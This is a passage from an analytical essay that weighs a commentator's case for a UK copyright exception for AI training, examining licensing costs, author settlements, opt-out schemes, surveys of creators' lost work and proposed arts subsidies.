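O'Malley first quotes officials' finding that existing law would remain "a significant constraint" on training competitive general-purpose models and "could inhibit wider AI development and adoption". He quotes it accurately, but he uses it to show that uncertainty harms ordinary companies, and on that point the officials wrote only "could". Elsewhere they suggest that copyright probably restricts adoption for only a small proportion of businesses.

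His second quotation is more misleading. He writes that officials concluded licensing "could dampen UK development and adoption of AI" and hold back growth across the economy. In the original, officials say this would happen if licences cost too much compared with what developers can earn in Britain, and some developers delayed or withdrew their products as a result. O'Malley leaves out that condition and the preceding sentence, in which officials say the same option may increase payments to rights-holders and help the creative industries grow.

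The option in that passage would also apply British copyright rules to models trained abroad. O'Malley cannot easily assume that British law applies only within Britain when he discusses its benefits, but also applies abroad when he discusses its drawbacks. If Britain required licences only for training in Britain, foreign developers would have no new reason to withdraw, and Britain would mainly lose domestic training and fine-tuning.

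Officials are also unsure how likely a withdrawal is. They mention that Meta cancelled the European release of one of its Llama models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. But they have not seen leading developers do the same over the EU's newer transparency rules.

They are just as cautious about the benefits of an exception. They cite research finding that technology and hardware firms spend about 5% more on research and development in countries with fair use, though such countries may differ in other ways that attract research. Researchers at the University of Cambridge argue that unregulated use of generative AI would not guarantee growth and could damage the creative sector.

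### Whether payment requires tracing

O'Malley also objects to licensing on technical grounds. He argues that when a model answers a question, it is very difficult and perhaps impossible to identify which works in the training data contributed to the answer, and therefore to work out whom to pay.

He compares this to asking someone what they know about the First World War. They might have learned it from books, school, the television comedy *Blackadder Goes Forth* and friends in the pub, and they could not name the source of each fact. The comparison works well for a model's general knowledge, because training on a vast number of works adjusts the same weights without recording which work changed which weights.

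The objection applies to a royalty on each answer, like the one a songwriter receives when a radio station plays a song, but not to a fee for using a collection of works in training. If a publisher licenses 10,000 books to a developer for a fixed sum, the two sides need only agree on a list of books and a price. In O'Malley's example, the school could buy its history textbooks without knowing which facts each pupil would remember.

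Developers already buy works in this way, and some websites are starting to charge for access. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, is introducing a system that charges AI crawlers when they visit a page, before any training.

Even payment per answer can work for some products. When a chatbot searches the web before answering, its operator can record which pages it retrieves. According to CCIA, most licensing agreements between rights-holders and developers focus on value to the user at this output stage. O'Malley's objection therefore rules out only one of several ways of paying for training.

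### What AI companies could pay

A reader replying to O'Malley's essay argued that under strict copyright law AI companies could still have all the training material they wanted, but would "just have to pay". The reader found it telling that the companies spend so much on lobbyists instead.

AI developers pay for some training material. Researchers counted about 14 major deals in 2024 with content companies based in Britain, all signed by just four American AI companies. Reddit began requiring permission to scrape its site, and has sold licences to OpenAI and Google. Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay HarperCollins authors $2,500 for each book it trained on, and hundreds accepted.

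Most known deals involve large rights-holders and material that is private or has restricted access. They show that developers will pay for valuable work they cannot easily get for free, but there is much less evidence of a market for work that anyone can read online.

CCIA adds that every deal Oliver and Ohlbaum cited involved at least one American organisation, and that developers in the United States can rely on fair use. It concludes that an exception would not end licensing in Britain. That seems right for private archives. But fair use is still disputed in the American courts, and some companies may be buying licences partly to avoid being sued. A clear British exception would remove that reason to pay.

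Anthropic's settlement with authors gives another indication of price. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the deal received final approval in July 2026, according to *The Rio Times* in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement covers nearly half a million books, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees.

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* covered the piracy claims, so the sum was not the price of a training licence. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle. A company that bought the books legally would not face the same claim.

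Still, a leading developer could probably afford to license many books. Paying authors for a million books at the HarperCollins rate would cost $2.5 billion. That is about four months of spending on computing under Anthropic's contract with Nscale, which averages $7.5 billion a year.

Web content is harder to pay for. If a developer set aside $1 billion for ten billion web pages, each page would earn ten cents, and a blogger with 300 posts would receive $30. Officials also doubt that paying individual authors would be practical at the scale of modern models. At the HarperCollins rate, a publisher with 100,000 books could earn $250 million, while the author of one book would receive a useful sum but not enough to live on.

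Licensing would also favour large developers. Anthropic might find $2.5 billion for books, but a British start-up could not. Officials expect the companies with the most capital to cope best with a universal licensing rule. A collective licence, in which one organisation sells permission to use many owners' works, would at least save a small company from negotiating with each owner. Publishers' Licensing Services told the News Media Association in March 2026 that it was developing such licences with its partners. The company in Leeds could then fine-tune its model legally in Britain without a new exception, if the licence covered its engineering articles and the company could afford it.

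## What O'Malley offers creators, and how critics reply

Licensing would pay creators something for training, though often not much. Since O'Malley rejects it, he needs to say what they would get instead. He calls for "new ways to support the creative industries", suggesting that growth from AI could pay for arts subsidies and predicting that audiences will keep paying extra for human work.

### Consent and human learning

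O'Malley accepts that scraping may "feel like a violation" to creators, and he has a stake in the issue because he sells his own writing by subscription. But he thinks the question for ministers is whether restricting training would protect anyone.

His argument therefore rests on consequences, and he never claims that a model learns from books as a person does. A reader who supported him commented that training might not differ much from the way artists take inspiration from one another, but O'Malley's argument doesn't depend on this. His own comparison with human memory is only about the difficulty of tracing sources.

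Judge Alsup, who heard the authors' case against Anthropic, also compared a language model to an author who had learned from books. Stratechery's *Content and Community* gives the analogy some credence but concedes that AI works on a vastly different scale. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, a group of rights-holders, AI businesses and creative organisations, rejects it in *Copyright and AI Mythbuster*. The coalition argues that developers scrape millions of works, whereas a person reads one book at a time, and that somebody has paid for the books in a library.

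The point about payment is weaker than the one about scale. A developer that buys every book it trains on has paid too, and people read free web pages every day. Scale was also the harder point to answer in the earlier comparison with Joan Didion.

Some creators object on principle, whatever the consequences. A novelist might think that a company wrongs her by training on her book without asking, even if she loses no money. The Association of Photographers argues partly in these terms in *Brave New World?* (2026), describing unauthorised use of creative work as a violation of privacy and intellectual property rights.

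A writer can still object to Britain allowing AI training on her book even if, as O'Malley points out, a developer in California will train on it anyway. Britain banned fur farming in the early 2000s but still allowed fur imports. The ban may have done little for animals abroad, but its supporters could still think Britain was right to take no part in fur farming.

A better answer would be that copyright has never given owners complete control. British law already lets non-commercial researchers mine the novel without permission and lets reviewers quote from it. Anyone who accepts those exceptions thinks a public benefit can sometimes outweigh consent. The disagreement is then about how large the benefit must be and whether it matters that a company profits. O'Malley does not make this argument, so his essay gives the novelist no reason to change her mind.

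Few people seem to have replied to O'Malley directly. He joked that restricting creators' rights would lead Judi Dench and other actors to criticise ministers on the news. The reader who wrote that AI companies would "just have to pay" also objected that this was not a case of Dench "clutching her pearls". The other critics discussed here were mostly answering ministers or technology companies whose views O'Malley partly shares, and several wrote before his essay appeared.

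### The subsidy

If AI proves as transformative as expected, O'Malley hopes Britain can use some of the extra money to subsidise things that are "nice to have but unprofitable", such as the arts. He does not specify a tax, a fund or an amount, or say who would qualify.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on those details. If a copyright exception added £22 billion a year to the economy, a tenth of the gain in Public First's study, the Treasury might receive about £8 billion, since taxes take a little over a third of British GDP. If ministers gave 5% of that to the arts, theatres and orchestras would share a generous £400 million a year. But the Association of Photographers says the creative industries have more than 2.4 million jobs, and an even split would come to about £170 for each.

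The money could also miss the people who lose the most. Arts funders usually support work that the market does not, such as opera or experimental theatre. An illustrator who draws food packaging has never needed a grant, because clients pay her. If they switch to AI, a fund for unprofitable art might not help her. She would probably lose her income before any growth reached the Treasury, and would then depend on ministers choosing every year to spend money on artists instead of hospitals.

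O'Malley could have proposed a levy instead. Several European countries, including Germany and France, let people copy music for private use, charge the companies that sell recording devices and blank discs, and pass the money to creators. Britain could permit training and charge AI companies a percentage of their British sales. The levy would apply wherever a developer trained its model, so it would avoid O'Malley's main objection to British restrictions. But it would make AI somewhat more expensive for British businesses, and somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money.

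Ministers have not given details either. In October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee of MPs that oversees culture policy, asked them what they were doing to support licensing for smaller and independent creators. In her letter, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject.

### Whether audiences will pay for human work

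O'Malley predicts that people will pay a premium for human work even when anyone can generate Hollywood-quality pictures on a phone. He thinks they value a "parasocial" connection with the artist, the one-sided attachment fans form to someone they have never met. He points to YouTube, where viewers become invested in the success of individual creators, and to concerts, where a whole crowd sings the same song.

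YouTube shows that audiences like following a person, but most of its growth came before audiences had a convincing AI alternative. The concert example has better historical support. Gallup recalls that people once feared the phonograph would replace live performance, but recordings created new markets and concerts remained central to musical life. But Gallup also notes that photography reduced demand for portrait painting. Sitters who mainly wanted a likeness no longer needed a painter.

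Much creative work is more like the portrait than the concert. Readers may follow a crime novelist in translation for years without learning the translator's name. Few listeners know which session musicians played on a hit record. Guadamuz (2026), in *The future of the creative industries and AI*, expects cafés to save on royalties by playing AI music, and thinks most customers won't care because the music is only for atmosphere.

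Newcomers may have the most to lose. A photographer quoted in PetaPixel's *Photographers Raise Concerns as AI Use Surges Among Clients* (2026) worried about the disappearance of "boring, forgettable 'functional' photography", the kind of job beginners learn on. O'Malley may be right that established artists can charge a premium, but AI could still remove the work newcomers need to become established.

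Audiences also need to know what they are paying for. Guadamuz writes that musicians who admit to using AI get abuse for it, and he expects most to keep quiet. The abuse suggests that O'Malley is right about how much some listeners care, but if musicians do keep quiet, those listeners will find it hard to act on their preference. The Entertainment Strategy Guy, in *One Future of Post-AI Generated Art*, makes a prediction much like O'Malley's and adds that proving a human made the work will be key. Labelling would probably help O'Malley's prediction come true, but he does not discuss it.

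### What creators have lost

The best-known British figures come from the Association of Photographers. In February 2025, according to the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, 58.1% of the association's members reported losing work to generative AI, with an average loss of £14,400. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* gives a total loss of about £43.2 million for the whole membership, which is £14,400 multiplied by 3,000. That total is probably much too high, because it applies the average loss to every member, including students and agencies.

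The association repeated the survey in January 2026, and about 600 members, a fifth of the total, replied. The share who had lost work was still 58%, but Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that the average loss had risen by 142% to £34,900. The association's press release mistakenly described this as a 142% fall in income. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that respondents' income rose by 10%, while the number of commissioned images they licensed fell by 65%. Perhaps they charged more for fewer jobs, or would have earned more without AI.

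The average may also be based on very few people. PetaPixel's figures imply total reported losses of about £1 million, which is 29 times the average of £34,900. It looks as though only about 29 of the roughly 350 respondents who said they had lost work also said how much they had lost.

Illustrators report a similar trend. In a 2026 Association of Illustrators survey of 549 people, 46% had lost at least one job because a client chose AI, up 14 percentage points in a year, as Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*. More than half said their income had fallen in the past year. Clients had hired 36% of respondents to copy an AI-generated picture. Those clients were still paying a person to make the picture, but hardly for the connection with an artist that O'Malley describes.

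All these surveys come from organisations that campaign on the issue, and people who have lost work have more reason to reply. Other surveys mostly measure opinion:

- Almost three-quarters of British musicians think unregulated generative AI threatens their living, according to The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers*.
- More than 90% of respondents to a worldwide survey of nearly 2,000 people agreed that AI had damaged rights-holders' earnings (Albanese, 2026, *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues*).

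In Japan, whose law permits most AI training, about 12% of creative professionals said generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. The British surveys asked about lost jobs rather than lost income, so the comparison can't show that permissive law protects creators, but it also gives no sign that Britain's stricter law has protected them.

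Researchers have also looked for effects without relying on creators' own explanations. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists share illustrations. After an AI launch, illustrations received fewer bookmarks. Artists who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than other artists did. This is good evidence of competition, although bookmarks and uploads do not measure income.

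Evidence on hours is more reassuring. Semafor's *AI is changing how artists work, research says* describes an analysis of Gallup polling in which even the artists most exposed to AI worked slightly more hours in 2024 than in 2022. But the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI* suggests that artists may be doing more drafts and experiments without earning more. AI has also improved a great deal since 2024.

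### Lost commissions and lost licence fees

The British surveys mainly measure lost commissions, which are different from lost licence fees. Suppose a magazine would have paid an illustrator £600 for a drawing but uses an image generator instead. She loses £600 wherever the generator was trained, and even if the developer had a licence for every picture used in training.

If the developer also copied her portfolio without paying, she has lost a licence fee as well. That fee might be as small as the blogger's $30 in the earlier example. The reported average losses of £14,400 and £34,900 are therefore a poor guide to what creators would earn from licensing. A British training ban would probably prevent few of those losses, because foreign models would still compete for the same jobs.

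Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, is one of the most prominent critics of unlicensed training. He resigned from Stability AI in 2023 because the company defended such training as fair use, and he later organised a statement against it that more than 40,000 people signed. His main argument is that developers should need creators' permission because generative AI competes with the people whose work it was built from. Paul Fleming, who leads the performers' union Equity, makes much the same complaint in The Stage's *On the brink*, calling this competition "particularly galling".

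This is a strong argument for paying creators, but licensing would not necessarily save their commissions. Newton-Rex himself points out that some AI companies already license all their training data, and one of their generators could also replace the Bristol illustrator. Licensing would protect her only if it made generators more expensive, or if so many creators refused to license their work that generators got worse.

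Creators disagree about whether they would license their work for AI training. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition cites a poll of 1,000 artists in which 84% were willing to join a licensing scheme for training. But in the photographers' survey of January 2026, 89.9% said they were not interested in licensing their images for machine learning. A better licensing market would do little for creators who don't want to license their work at all.

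### Why critics think opt-outs fail

An opt-out would let creators refuse to have their work used for training, but Newton-Rex thinks it would rarely work. He gives the example of a composer whose publisher sells sheet music to a choir, which records the piece for a radio station to broadcast. The composer has no practical way to attach an opt-out to that recording. Even a successful opt-out may come too late, because developers can keep using models they have already trained and train new models on the output of the old ones.

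Newton-Rex also argues that most people would never use an opt-out. In one music scheme that published its numbers, fewer than 10% of those eligible opted out, yet in polls around 90% of creators object to unlicensed training. He concludes that people do not know they can opt out or how to do it. One scheme is weak evidence, and some musicians may have stayed in for other reasons, such as a share of the revenue. But he also cites a survey in which 60% of artists had never heard of robots.txt.

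The Creative Rights in AI Coalition compares an opt-out to making record shop owners enforce the law against theft themselves. It adds that developers often ignore robots.txt, and that Meta trained on LibGen, a pirate library whose copies no author controls. Those last two complaints are about enforcement, and a developer that ignores an opt-out might ignore a licensing rule too. The coalition's argument about the burden on creators is stronger, because an opt-out lets a developer use the work of an illustrator who does nothing, and licensing does not.

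None of this directly answers O'Malley, because he does not propose an opt-out. If anything, it helps his argument, since he also thinks the compromises are illusory. He concludes that Britain should permit training, while Newton-Rex and the coalition conclude that it should enforce its existing law.

University of Cambridge researchers make an objection that does apply to O'Malley. They agree that opt-outs are not foolproof, but they urge caution about any TDM exception, with or without an opt-out, until there is a robust economic analysis of its effect on the creative industries. Neither the government's assessment nor Public First's study provides that analysis, so O'Malley is recommending an exception without it. The researchers would rather the government encouraged fair licensing and required developers to disclose where their data came from.
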